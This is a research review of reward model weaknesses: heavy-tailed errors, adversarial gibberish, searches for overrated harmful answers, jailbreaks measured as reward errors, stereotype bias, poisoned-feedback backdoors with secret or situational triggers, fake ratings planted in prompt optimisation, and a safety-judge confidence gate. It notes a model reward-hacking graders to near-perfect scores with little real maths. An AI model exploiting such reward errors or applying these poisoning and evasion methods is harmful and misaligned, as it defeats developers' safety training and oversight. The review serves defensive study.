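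Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, worked out when a KL penalty can limit the harm from a reward model's errors. If an answer has probability q under the starting model, always giving it is worthwhile only when its extra score exceeds β × log(1/q), where β is the weight of the penalty. The penalty can fail when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than any exponential curve as the error gets larger. Some overrated answers then score highly enough to outweigh their rarity, so a policy can get an enormous reward while staying close to the starting model and writing no better answers. If errors are light-tailed, so that large ones quickly become rare, and are independent of true quality, optimisation under the penalty can still improve the answers.

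Kwa and colleagues found that the reward models they examined seemed to have light-tailed score distributions. They also ran a gradient-guided search for strings that Starling 7B-alpha, an older reward model, would score highly. The best string scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary answers from a Llama chat model. Its log-probability under the chat model was about −1,340. If the chat model produced this string 1 per cent of the time, its average score would rise by only about 0.02, with a KL divergence of 13.35 from the original model.

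TOMPA's gibberish gains far more, but it is also much longer. If each token were as improbable as those in the Starling string, 2,048 of them would have a log-probability of around −20,600. With β at 0.01, the penalty for always writing such a text would be 206 points, far more than the 26 it gains. But repetition is easy for language models to predict. If it cut the average penalty per token to a tenth, the total would be about 21 points, less than the gain. Zhang and colleagues don't report these probabilities, so it is unclear which figure is closer.

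An ordinary policy probably wouldn't find TOMPA's patterns by accident. Training can reinforce high-scoring gibberish only after the policy writes something like it. The length test suggests that partial versions score worse than good answers, which would make the policy unlikely to learn the full patterns gradually.

A KL penalty acts only during training, so it does nothing when someone submits finished text for scoring. Malik and colleagues mention that developers also use reward models to filter data. If a filter kept the highest-scoring submissions from outside contributors, TOMPA's gibberish could get through.

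### Would a fluency check catch it?

A person would reject TOMPA's text at a glance, and a fairly simple automatic check probably would too. Zhang and colleagues suggest training reward models on TOMPA's examples as a defence, but leave this to future work.

A fluency check is less promising against other attacks on the same reward model. Tamber and colleagues also tested swapping words for plausible alternatives, which produces much more readable text than simple edits or gradient-guided swaps. This attack succeeded 93.7 per cent of the time against the Llama target. A strict filter might still catch some of these answers, since hundreds of swaps can make a text read oddly.

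The step-by-step graders in *Reward Under Attack* would gain even less from such a check. They rewarded answers that merely sounded like careful reasoning. A model trained to raise its grades earned nearly perfect scores while getting less than 4 per cent of the mathematics right.

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that superficial changes to an answer can lead language models used as judges to wrongly accept it, although training on additional examples made them more robust.

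### Gibberish and harmful content

TOMPA's text is useless to someone who wants dangerous instructions. The attack optimises only the score, and the table destroys the meaning of whatever the attacker wrote, so the results are not direct evidence about harmful text.

An attacker might try adding high-scoring gibberish to a readable harmful answer. There is some evidence from mathematics that this can work. *Reward Under Attack* found that 100-token sequences, optimised using the gradients of a model that grades mathematical steps, could push its reward for logically flawed reasoning above 0.9. Nobody has shown that TOMPA's patterns would do the same for a harmful answer, and if they only work at nearly 2,000 tokens, the addition would be easy to notice.

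## Harmful answers that reward models prefer to safe ones

Adv-RM and TOMPA find bad text that scores well, but neither searches specifically for harmful text. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) searched for scoring errors on preference data about safety, where the rejected answer is often the more harmful one. Their method, REFORM, uses the reward model to guide the search and then retrains the model on the errors.

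### Searching with the reward model's own scores

Adv-RM uses disagreement between two models to infer that an answer is bad. REFORM instead starts with language models trained to write either harmful or safe answers. To get harmful answers, the researchers swap the labels in the preference data and train a policy on them, so that it tends to write what people rejected. They get safe answers from a policy trained on the original labels.

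The policy then writes one token at a time. At each step the method takes the five tokens with the highest probability under the policy, adds each in turn to the unfinished answer, and scores the result with the reward model. For a harmful answer, it keeps the token with the highest value of

reward score + α × log(probability of the token under the policy),

where α sets how much fluency counts. For a safe answer the search looks for low scores instead. Limiting the choice to five likely tokens should keep the text readable and of the intended kind.

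Reward models are trained on complete answers, so using one to score an unfinished answer is an approximation. The exact method would average the score over every possible ending, which would take far too much computation. Pathmanathan and Huang accept that the approximation is imperfect in theory and rely on earlier work that found it good enough in practice.

The reward model fails if it scores a harmful variant above the preferred answer in the original pair, or a safe variant below the rejected answer.

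### What the search found

The researchers used 512 test pairs each from Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless comparisons and BeaverTails, a safety dataset from Peking University. They compared REFORM with changing the text at random and with asking a large language model to vary features that might affect the score. They used Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 to check whether the variants were still as harmful or harmless as the originals.

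REFORM was clearly better than the simpler methods at finding safe answers with low scores. The simpler methods also found harmful answers with high scores, and REFORM missed some of these. It found more when it considered ten tokens at each step instead of five, but the text became less readable. The simpler methods' success is somewhat worrying for safety, since it means that people can find overrated harmful answers without knowing anything about the particular reward model.

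The published examples also show that the preferred answer in the data is sometimes harmful. One prompt asks for help with a cyberattack, and both answers in the original pair provide it. The reward model gave them 3.28 and 2.08, but gave −1.21 to a refusal with misspellings and erratic capital letters. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, these scores imply a 96 per cent chance that a person would prefer even the lower-scoring harmful answer to the refusal. On another prompt, about stealing personal data, a misspelled harmful answer scored 6.03, while the answer that annotators had preferred, also harmful, scored 3.38.

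When both answers in a training pair are harmful, "preferred" only means that people disliked one less than the other. A reward model learns that ranking, but learns nothing from the pair about refusing. The examples are hand-picked, so they are weak evidence of how common the problem is.

### Retraining on the failures

Pathmanathan and Huang search for variants of only the 5 per cent of training pairs with the lowest loss, which are the pairs the reward model already ranks correctly with the most confidence. They chose these because earlier work suggested that such pairs have a large influence on training. They put each failure into a new pair with the correct label, then train a new reward model from scratch on the old and new pairs together.

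The Helpful-Harmless training set grows from 42,537 pairs to 46,790, and BeaverTails from 73,907 to 81,297. Both increases are 10 per cent, the most that two variants per selected pair could add, so either every variant was a failure or these totals count the variants before filtering. RRM, a rival method that builds extra pairs from existing answers, needs eight times the original data.

To test robustness, the researchers had Llama-3 70B pad test answers, capitalise or misspell harmful words, or repeat harmful phrases, then measured how far the share of correctly ranked pairs fell. In the abstract of the 2026 conference version, Pathmanathan and Huang report an average improvement of 35 to 45 per cent across models including Mistral-7B and Qwen-14B. Capitalisation was a partial exception, with a slight drop.

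The formula for this test alters only the preferred answer, so it measures whether a garbled safe answer still scores higher than a worse one. An attacker would care more about whether a disguised harmful answer can outscore a safe one, which the 35 to 45 per cent figure doesn't measure.

Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 63.28 to 62.69 per cent on Helpful-Harmless and from 68.75 to 67.01 per cent on BeaverTails. With 512 test pairs, these drops amount to three and nine pairs, which could easily be chance. Training from scratch seems to be necessary. Fine-tuning the existing BeaverTails reward model on the new pairs alone reduced accuracy to 51.51 per cent, barely better than guessing, and adding a penalty for changing the model's internal representations raised it only to 52.32 per cent.

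The original accuracies are arguably the bigger concern. Before any search, these reward models ranked about a third of ordinary pairs differently from the human label. Some of those pairs are probably close calls that people would also disagree on.

Pathmanathan and Huang also used the retrained reward model for best-of-16 selection and for two kinds of policy training. Gemini rated the resulting answers as slightly less harmful than before, or about the same. They attribute this to removing misleading cues, but do not claim that the reward model now resists every kind of rewording. They also labeled the new pairs automatically, and further human checking could improve those labels.

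### Jailbreaks as reward errors

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a safety-trained language model to give an answer it would normally refuse. *Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2024) argues that jailbreaks work where the reward used in training ranks a harmful answer above a harmless one. Developers rarely publish that reward, so the researchers estimate it from the trained model's behaviour.

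Running the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty backwards gives an answer's score from its probabilities before and after training, up to a constant that is the same for every answer to a prompt. Xie and colleagues call the logarithm of the ratio the implicit reward:

implicit reward = log(probability under the trained model / probability under the starting model).

ReGap is the implicit reward of a harmless answer minus that of a harmful one. The constant cancels in the subtraction.

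Suppose the starting model refuses a dangerous request 1 per cent of the time and gives a particular harmful answer 4 per cent of the time. Safety training changes these figures to 50 and 0.5 per cent. The refusal's implicit reward is log(50/1), or about 3.9, and the harmful answer's is log(0.5/4), or about −2.1. ReGap is the difference, about 6. If somebody rewords the request and the trained model goes back to 1 and 4 per cent, while the starting model's figures stay the same, ReGap is 0 and safety training makes no difference to the choice between those two answers. A negative ReGap means training has favoured the harmful one.

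Xie and colleagues first checked ReGap on five language models with planted triggers for harmful behaviour. ReGap was negative for about 20 per cent of prompts without a trigger, about 40 per cent of prompts with triggers planted in the other models, and nearly 99 per cent of prompts with the model's own trigger. The harmful answers in this test came from the same model with its trigger present, so the last figure mainly confirms that ReGap works as intended.

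In a harder test, the researchers used ReGap to tell successful jailbreaks of Vicuna-13B, an open chat model, from failed ones. Given one of each at random, ReGap ranked them correctly 97 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent for the usual measure, which uses only the probability of one target harmful answer. Prompts with a negative ReGap almost always worked. But the researchers counted a jailbreak as successful if the answer contained no standard refusal phrase, and such an answer may not be much use to someone who wants to do harm.

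The researchers also built an attack that searches for prompts with a low ReGap. Within ten attempts per request, it succeeded on 94.2 per cent of test requests against Vicuna-13B and all of them against Mistral-7B, but only 10.6 per cent against Llama-2-7B-chat. Some attacks on the Llama model succeeded even though ReGap stayed positive for every test request, so a positive ReGap does not guarantee a refusal. ReGap compares only two of the many possible answers, and a harmful answer that was very likely before training can remain likely even after training reduces its probability.

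A language model fine-tuned on example answers has an implicit reward even if its developers never used a reward model. A low ReGap may therefore come from a reward model that overrated harmful answers, or from training that never covered the kind of prompt being tested. Xie and colleagues show that the trained model behaves as though its reward were wrong, which is some evidence, but not proof, that an actual reward model made the mistake.

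These 2024 results come from models that are now several generations old, so the success rates are weak evidence about current systems. The idea of recovering a reward from an aligned model has lasted better, and Qian and colleagues' 2026 reward-stealing attack also depends on it. *ARES*, another later project, addresses the ambiguity more directly. It searches for cases in which the language model behaves unsafely and its reward model fails to penalise it, then tries to repair both. More training against the same scores can teach the language model to avoid a harmful answer only if the reward model penalises that answer.

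### How often reward models choose the undesirable answer

REFORM's examples come from a search for errors. By contrast, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Misaligned by Reward*, measured how often reward models err on existing tests of social judgement, with no attacker involved. The first version covered five older public reward models and two chat models used as scorers. A revision, titled *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, examines five leading reward models in detail.

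The researchers turned each test into preference pairs and counted how often the desirable answer scored higher.

| Domain | How they made the pairs | Best older scorer | Five leading reward models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | A safe and an unsafe answer to the same prompt | 70.5% | 84–92% |
| Morality | Two actions in the same situation, one of which breaks a social norm | 69.6% | 88–95% |
| Ethics | Contrasting judgements about duty, justice, virtue, well-being and common sense | 66.5% | 70–75% |

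The morality test omits the sentence that states the norm, so the reward model must score the better action higher without being given the rule. Results on some ethics parts of the test were close to chance, which the researchers attribute to the test's format. The safety test is probably the most relevant to dangerous advice, and the leading reward models still scored the unsafe answer higher in 8 to 16 per cent of its pairs.

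One older reward model, Beaver 7B, scored the unsafe answer higher in 86 per cent of the safety pairs. Its developers trained it to score helpfulness and built a separate model to score harm, which probably explains much of the result. A developer who used the helpfulness scorer alone would usually be selecting for unsafe answers.

These pairwise figures are hard to convert into a risk for best-of-N selection, because the risk depends on how the errors are distributed. With an error rate of 10 per cent and one harmful candidate among 16, the harmful candidate will almost never beat all 15 safe ones if the errors are random, but if the reward model is wrong about the same 10 per cent of prompts every time, it could win on all of those prompts. Ghazaryan and Dönmez warn that best-of-N results may differ from their pairwise results, but they did not test this.

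Testing for bias requires a different kind of pair, because there is often no correct answer. In one test, the researchers took 2,123 contexts from StereoSet, a collection of sentences about social groups, and compared the scores for a stereotypical continuation and one that contradicts the stereotype. Skywork-8B, one of the leading models, scored the stereotype higher in 51 per cent of pairs overall, because opposite tendencies nearly cancelled out. The figure was 64 per cent for gender and 58 per cent for occupations, but 43 per cent for race and 40 per cent for religion. All five leading models favoured gender stereotypes, and four favoured occupational ones. In a wider group of 16 reward models, 12 significantly favoured gender stereotypes and none significantly favoured the reverse.

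Another test used pairs of sentences about somebody at work that differed only in the pronoun. Skywork-8B scored the male version higher in 73 per cent of pairs, while two other leading models tended to favour the female version. ArmoRM-8B showed no preference, but it had the strongest gender bias of the five models on StereoSet, so a developer who ran only the pronoun test would have missed this bias.

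Avoiding stereotypes can also lead a reward model to prefer irrelevant text. Four of the five leading models scored a stereotypical but relevant sentence above an irrelevant one in 87 to 95 per cent of pairs, as models that take account of context should. InternLM2-7B, which avoided stereotypes most strongly, scored the irrelevant sentence higher in 56 per cent of pairs. This result is fragile, because the model behaved like the others when it was explicitly instructed to continue the text.

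Across 24 reward models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to do better on the safety test (rank correlation 0.67), but their scores had almost no correlation with the size of their gender bias in the pronoun test (−0.09). The tests are all in English and reflect the norms of the people who wrote them, so they can't show how the same models would treat stereotypes that matter elsewhere.

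*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) reached a similar conclusion by comparing reward models with the opinions of different demographic groups. The models matched several groups poorly and could systematically reward harmful stereotypes. Steering the scores towards a particular group with a prompt was not enough to fix this, which suggests that instructions alone may not adapt a general reward model to a community.

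### Which refusals score well

A safe answer can take several forms, and a reward model has to score each one above a harmful answer. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares a flat refusal, a refusal with reasons, an offer of something related, full compliance and a fifth response, which the researchers call partial compliance. In partial compliance, the model gives general information without usable details and never says it is refusing.

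Zheng and colleagues gave 480 people scenarios with harmless or malicious motives and collected 3,840 ratings of answers. Partial compliance reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with flat refusals, making it the best-received alternative to full compliance. When the researchers scored the strategies with six reward models, the reward models undervalued partial compliance. Current language models mostly refuse, with or without an explanation, and the reward models often reinforce that pattern.

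This error appears to make a system too abrupt rather than unsafe, but it could affect safety if the policy has learned to answer risky questions in general terms. Giving those safe answers low scores narrows the gap between their scores and those of harmful answers. A reward model that favors the wording of refusals might also overrate an answer that opens with a refusal and then complies.

More troubling, the participants themselves liked full compliance best whatever motive the scenario gave them, even a malicious one. A reward model that predicted their approval perfectly would therefore score harmful help above a refusal. Developers can avoid this by asking annotators to judge safety separately from satisfaction, but a dataset built from ordinary users' ratings would contain this preference from the start.

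### Mistakes that an attacker could use

Most of these errors are ordinary mistakes that appear without an adversarial search, including the gender bias that Ghazaryan and Dönmez found and the low scores that partial compliance receives. They probably come from the preference data, the language model underneath the reward model, or both. Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that the family of the underlying language model predicted stereotype avoidance better than benchmark rank did.

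REFORM's search is closer to an attack, though it is meant to help repair the reward model. It quickly finds and exploits many gaps that the model already has. Someone with access to the model's scores could run the same search and skip the retraining. The simpler methods also succeeded on harmful answers, which suggests that an attacker may not even need the scores.

When a reward model filters outside text for training data, harmful answers that it overrates could get through, as TOMPA's gibberish could. Pathmanathan and Huang argue that a reward model's tolerance for garbled text does little damage in policy training if the starting policy never writes such text. That seems right for misspellings and stray capitals, but it is less reassuring for stereotypes or fluent harmful advice, which a policy may write often enough for training to reinforce.

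*Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes a case that is hard to classify as either an attack or a mistake. Developers often build preference pairs from the answers of the model they are about to train, so that model influences its own training data. If its biased answers are also its best-written ones, annotators may choose them for the writing, but the label records only which answer they chose. Training can then strengthen the bias, even though the annotators acted in good faith.

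## Poisoned human feedback that teaches a reward model to favour harm

A malicious annotator can plant a far more specific error than the biases that honest annotators pass on by accident. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) shows how to make a reward model favour harmful answers whenever a secret word appears in the prompt and behave normally otherwise. Researchers call this hidden behaviour a backdoor and the secret word its trigger. If the backdoor carries over to the finished assistant, anyone who knows the trigger can get help that the assistant refuses to everyone else.

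### The annotator and the trigger

The attacker is an ordinary annotator in a setup modelled on the way Anthropic collected its Helpful-Harmless comparisons. Each annotator writes a prompt, reads two answers from a language model and marks the more harmless one. The attacker instead writes a harmful request, adds the trigger at the end and marks the more harmful answer. The attacker can't write the answers, change the training code or label anything the policy writes later.

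For a safe and a harmful answer to the same request, the attack on the reward model succeeds if

score(safe) > score(harmful) without the trigger,

score(safe) < score(harmful) with the trigger.

The first line keeps the attack hidden, because a reward model that always scored harmful responses higher would fail the simplest test. The reversal also has to work on requests the attacker never wrote.

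Rando and Tramèr simulated the attack on about 42,500 of Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons. They added the trigger to a random subset of the prompts, swapped the labels on those pairs and trained reward models on the altered data. The table shows how often a 7-billion-parameter reward model scored the safer answer higher.

| Poisoned share | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
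| None | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% (212 pairs) | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% |

With only 212 poisoned pairs, the reward model prefers the harmful answer in more than half of the triggered tests. A perfect reversal would reduce its accuracy from 73 per cent to 27. Accuracy is already close to that level when 5 per cent of the data is poisoned, so further poison adds little. A model with 13 billion parameters gave similar results. Six other triggers also worked, including one that was a single token.

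Poisoning doesn't reduce the reward model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger, so a standard accuracy test would miss the attack. *Best-of-Venom* (2024) likewise found that reward models poisoned to favour or disfavour particular named entities did as well on clean preference data as unpoisoned models.

### The policy needs about ten times as much poison

Rando and Tramèr then trained policies of 7 and 13 billion parameters against the poisoned reward models. For each of 224 test prompts, they generated one answer with the trigger and one without, and scored both with a clean reward model. The trigger made little difference until 5 per cent of the pairs, or about 2,100, were poisoned. At that point, answers with the trigger became clearly more harmful, while answers without it stayed as safe as before.

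The threshold depends on how long the policy trains and which prompts are poisoned. With 3 per cent of the data poisoned, the attack worked if the policy trained on the prompts twice, or if all the poisoned prompts were about murder, although the murder backdoor generalised poorly to other topics. Two passes at 3 per cent expose the policy to more poisoned prompts than one pass at 5 per cent, but they produced a weaker backdoor, so the poisoned share seems to matter more than the number of exposures.

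The gap exists partly because the attacker loses control once policy training begins. The reward model then does the labelling, and a policy that has already learned to refuse rarely writes a harmful answer for it to reward.

A small amount of poison also gives the policy only a weak training signal towards harm. Rando and Tramèr reused the reward model's prompts in policy training, so at 0.5 per cent poisoning only one prompt in 200 carried the trigger. On triggered test pairs, that reward model scored the harmful answer higher 57.5 per cent of the time and the safe one higher 42.5 per cent, a margin of 15 points. At 5 per cent, ten times as many prompts carry the trigger and the margin is about 44 points. Multiplying the share of triggered prompts by the margin gives a total push towards harm about 29 times as strong as at 0.5 per cent. This crude measure ignores how far apart the scores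 are, but it suggests why a tenfold increase in poison can have such a large effect. Rando and Tramèr also suggest that RLHF may resist small amounts of poison because it has to tolerate a lot of honest disagreement between annotators.

Newer evidence supports the idea that the policy has to produce harmful answers before training can reward them. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) poisoned two stages of training, first separately and then together. In supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate example answers, they replaced 90 of 4,500 refusals (2 per cent) with harmful answers to triggered prompts. The model then complied with over 90 per cent of triggered harmful requests, but reinforcement learning against a clean reward model brought the rate close to zero. Poisoning 5 per cent of the reward model's training pairs,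 with clean fine-tuning data, had no meaningful effect on the policy in a small model, Qwen3 1.7B. When they poisoned both stages, the harmful behaviour came back. Fine-tuning had probably taught the policy to write harmful answers, and the reward model then reinforced them.

Rando and Tramèr also put their poisoned pairs into supervised fine-tuning, for simplicity, and state that the attack works without that step. Sanderson and colleagues' result on Qwen3 suggests that it sometimes fails without it, which complicates the 5 per cent figure.

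### What the gap means for a defender

A developer who tests only the finished policy could judge it safe even though its reward model is badly compromised. That reward model may later be used to train another policy, to train the same one for more passes, or to choose between finished answers. Best-of-N selection involves no policy training to weaken the attack, so if a triggered prompt yields even one harmful candidate, a reward model trained on data that is 0.5 per cent poisoned may well select it.

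The protection also depends on the training method. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. The pairs already contain the harmful answers, so the policy doesn't have to come up with them. *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (2024) found that poisoning 0.5 per cent of the data was enough against DPO if the attacker chose the pairs carefully. With randomly chosen pairs, Sanderson and colleagues needed 2 per cent to make the attack succeed every time on Qwen3 1.7B.

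Published poisoning rates may also be higher than an attacker needs. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) gives a method for converting a poisoned dataset into one that teaches the same reward function with fewer swapped labels. However, *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a proof by Nika and colleagues that an attacker who adds new pairs to a fixed dataset may need a large number of them.

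### From a secret word to a kind of situation

A strange word at the end of hundreds of prompts is easy to find once somebody looks for it. *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem with an attack called RankPoison, in which the annotator swaps labels without editing any prompts. RankPoison looks for pairs in which annotators rejected the longer answer, keeps those that a clean reward model scores almost equally, and swaps the labels where the difference in length is greatest. With 5 per cent of labels swapped, the policy wrote longer answers than an unpoisoned policy on 73 per cent of prompts. The attack was meant to run up costs, since companies charge by length, and the share of harmful answers rose only from 7.4 to 9.9 per cent. Another version was triggered by a common way of opening a question, which a filter for odd words would not catch.

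Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *GREAT*, went further and planted a cue with no fixed wording. Their backdoor is meant to activate whenever an angry user makes a violent request. They had GPT-4.1 write 4,700 angry messages across topics such as work, sport and family, then converted each into a list of numbers representing its meaning and style. They reduced these lists to ten dimensions, grouped similar messages and took the most central one from each group. They then added these messages to violent prompts in the training data and swapped the labels.

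The figures show how often Llama-3.1-8B, trained with DPO, gave a harmful answer to angry messages that had not appeared in training.

| What the attacker planted | 1% poison | 10% poison |
|---|---|---|
| One rare word | 47.8% | 51.2% |
| Angry messages chosen at random | 62.4% | 63.4% |
| Representative angry messages (GREAT) | 71.7% | 85.6% |

The model poisoned with a rare word gave harmful answers 47.8 per cent of the time, even though its trigger had nothing to do with anger. GREAT's 71.7 per cent should therefore be compared with that figure rather than with zero. The GREAT models also gave harmful answers to 24 and 28 per cent of normal inputs, so they weren't especially safe even without the trigger. Still, the backdoor clearly responds more to the situation than to particular words, and it worked equally well on angry messages about new topics.

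Most of these experiments use DPO, which involves no reward model. In a smaller test with a reward model and reinforcement learning, GREAT reached 65.5 per cent on Llama-3.2-3B with 1 per cent poison, compared with 43.7 per cent for the rare word. This seems to conflict with the 5 per cent threshold that Rando and Tramèr found. But Dutta and colleagues also poisoned the supervised fine-tuning data, the combination that Sanderson and colleagues found so effective, and they counted harmful answers with a GPT-4.1 judge instead of comparing reward scores.

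Dutta and colleagues tried six existing defences on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with 10 per cent of its training data poisoned. Without a defence, the model gave harmful answers to 75.8 per cent of unseen angry messages. Five defences, including a filter for out-of-place words and methods that look for unusual activations, left the rate between 70 and 75 per cent. The best, which merges the poisoned model's weights with those of other models, reduced it to 53.2 per cent. GPT-5.2 was better at spotting poisoned examples when the researchers told it what emotion to look for and how the messages were written, but a real defender wouldn't usually know either.

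### Fake feedback without any training

An attacker can also corrupt feedback in systems that never change a model's weights. In prompt optimisation, a language model repeatedly rewrites an assistant's standing instructions, the system prompt, to raise the scores of the assistant's answers. Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, tested several ways to make this process produce a dangerous system prompt. They measured the share of harmful test requests that the assistant fulfilled, and reported the highest share at any of 50 steps minus the starting share.

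| Attack on GPT-4.1 | Change in attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Harmful user queries only | −0.02 |
| Harmful queries, answers scored for correctness | +0.18 |
| Scores replaced with a measure of harmfulness | +0.48 |
| Fake ratings written into the queries | +0.23 |
| Fake ratings, answers scored for correctness | +0.48 |
| Fake ratings, with queries clearly marked off | +0.07 |

Harmful queries alone had no effect when the reward model scored answers for helpfulness, probably because its helpfulness scores partly reflected safety. Scoring for correctness instead removed that protection without any tampering, so a developer could weaken the system just by choosing a different measure.

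Replacing the scores raised the attack success rate by 48 percentage points, from 7 per cent to just over half. This attack assumes that the attacker controls the scores completely, for instance by breaking into an outside scoring service. With GPT-5.1, the same attack raised the rate by 24 percentage points, from about 1 per cent.

The fake-rating attack needs much less access. The attacker writes a made-up rating into each query, high for requests that tend to produce harmful answers and low for the rest, and the optimiser treats it as real feedback. The error occurs in the optimiser, and the reward model's own scores are unaffected. When only 10 per cent of the queries came from the harmful set, the rise was 0.10. The defence puts markers around each query so that the optimiser can distinguish it from the feedback. It is easy to add and did not reduce helpfulness.

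Zhao and colleagues ran each experiment once. Taking the highest of 50 measurements also tends to exaggerate a rise, though the small fall in the run with harmful queries suggests this effect is modest. The order of the larger results is probably right, but the gap between 0.18 and 0.23 could easily be due to chance.

### When every label is honest

*Alignment Tampering* measured how far a bias can spread through honest labels. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B so that, on prompts containing a common phrase, about half its answers were good but repeated an irrelevant keyword, and the rest were poor and omitted it. GPT-4.1 then ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts for helpfulness and harmlessness. The keyword appeared only in the chosen answer in 41.2 per cent of the resulting pairs, and only in the rejected answer in 0.12 per cent. Human annotators showed the same pattern, at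 36.1 and 1.3 per cent.

When two answers were otherwise alike, a reward model trained on these pairs scored the one with the keyword higher in 77 per cent of cases. Reinforcement learning and DPO each raised the share of answers with the keyword from 19 to 100 per cent, while best-of-16 selection raised it to 60 per cent. The researchers repeated the best-of-N test with nine other biases, including sexism, praise for particular brands and a desire to avoid being shut down, and all nine increased.

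Using an unpoisoned reward model doesn't solve the problem. Four public reward models scored answers without the keyword higher when all else was equal, but best-of-N selection with them still increased its use, because the policy's better answers were the ones that contained it. The increase disappeared when the researchers made answers with and without the keyword equally good.

The preference data can also pass the bias to a different model. Qwen3-4B did not initially associate the keyword with quality, but its keyword rate rose from 10 to 21 per cent when it trained against a reward model built from the biased pairs. In a separate best-of-N test, the bias carried over when 5 per cent of otherwise ordinary preference data had the keyword in the chosen answer but not in the rejected one.

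The researchers built the link between bias and quality on purpose, and it is not known whether the link arises in normal training. Someone who could tamper with the starting model could also create it, and checking annotators would not reveal the tampering because their labels would be correct.

The defences reduced the bias mostly by giving up quality. InfoRM, a reward model designed to ignore irrelevant features, held the keyword rate to 59 per cent, but its policy beat the starting model only 64 per cent of the time. WARM, which averages the weights of several reward models, won more than 90 per cent of comparisons, but the keyword rate reached 100 per cent. Retraining the reward model on fresh answers helped only in the later rounds, and quality also improved more slowly. A detector that looked for two separate clusters of answers found some affected prompts, but its false-positive rate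 was 56 per cent.

### Finding poisoned labels

The best published measurement of how well statistical methods detect poisoned pairs comes from image generation. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) tested detectors that looked for pairs with unusual reward scores. At a setting that wrongly flagged 5 per cent of clean pairs, the best detector caught 8.6 per cent of the poisoned ones. If 1 per cent of 10,000 pairs were poisoned, it would flag about 500 pairs, of which only about 9 would be poisoned. Detection may be easier in text, but safety data is meant to include harmful prompts and answers, so, as Rando and Tramèr point out, a developer can't find the poison just by searching for harmful content.

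Most methods for training on unreliable labels assume that the errors are random. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* identifies this limitation in methods that train on a fixed dataset and proposes versions of DPO that allow for a limited number of deliberately swapped labels.

A simpler precaution is to have one annotator write the prompt and another rank the answers. Rando and Tramèr suggested this but did not test it. An attacker working alone could then plant the trigger or swap the label on a given pair, but not both. Splitting the work would do less against RankPoison, which needs only the labels.

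### Why cultural preference data may be more exposed

Nobody appears to have tested a poisoning attack on preference data collected to represent a particular culture, so this argument is inferred from other experiments. If 1,000 people label equal shares of a dataset, each controls 0.1 per cent of it. With 200 people the share is 0.5 per cent, the level at which Rando and Tramèr's reward model began to favour harm, and with 20 it is 5 per cent, enough to change the policies they trained. These thresholds come from a dataset of about 42,500 pairs and might not hold for a much smaller one. If they do, one annotator in a pool of 200 or fewer could poison the reward model alone.

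A cultural dataset is also meant to record preferences that a general reward model gets wrong. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) builds reward models for individual countries and treats pairs on which local annotators disagree with a global reward model as evidence of real cultural difference. Labels swapped in favour of harm would usually disagree with the global model too. Suppose 500 of 10,000 pairs are poisoned, and the global model disagrees with all of them and with 30 per cent of the honest pairs. A developer who trained only on the disagreements would keep 3,350 pairs, and the poisoned share would rise from 5 to about 15 per cent. GREAT's method could also, in principle, use a dialect or a local topic as the cue, and a reviewer from outside the community might see nothing unusual.

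The closest experiment, in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), concerns small datasets in general. A small set of human labels trains a weak model, which then labels a larger pool of data for a stronger one. As the researchers poisoned more of the human labels, the weak model increasingly favoured harmful answers and the strong model became steadily more harmful. A cultural project that used a small set of local labels in this way would run the same risk.

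A developer with 20 annotators can get to know them personally and compare their work, which is impossible with thousands of anonymous users. Having three people label each pair and using the majority label would also stop a lone attacker from swapping any label on which the other two agree. But this triples the labelling, and projects with few annotators are least able to take on the extra work.

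## A safety judge used as the reward

Poisoning requires someone to corrupt the feedback. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) tests whether ordinary training would find a scorer's errors without an attacker. The scorer is a safety judge, so its errors matter more directly than a bias towards long answers or bullet points. If a policy drifts towards those errors, it will give more harmful answers that the judge labels safe.

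The judge is Jev, a commercial model from the company TypeSafe. Jev writes no text. It receives a prompt, a response and a fixed yes-or-no question, and returns the probability of "yes". One question is whether the response meaningfully helps to cause harm. For harmful prompts, the policy's reward is

1 − probability that the response is harmful.

For harmless prompts, the reward is 1 minus the probability that the response is a refusal, since a policy could otherwise get the maximum reward by refusing everything. The method needs no preference pairs or trained reward model, and Jev's fees for a typical training run were about two dollars.

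### The confidence gate

A developer can save money by using a cheap judge for the easy cases and sending the rest to a stronger one. A confidence gate sorts the cases. If p is the probability of harm, Jev's confidence is the larger of p and 1 − p, so it is 0.96 whether p is 0.96 or 0.04. Lee and colleagues keep Jev's verdict when its confidence is at least 0.93 and otherwise send the case to a second judge, GPT-4o mini.

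The gate is most vulnerable when Jev passes a harmful answer as safe with a confidence of at least 0.93. These answers never reach the second judge, so upgrading it would not help.

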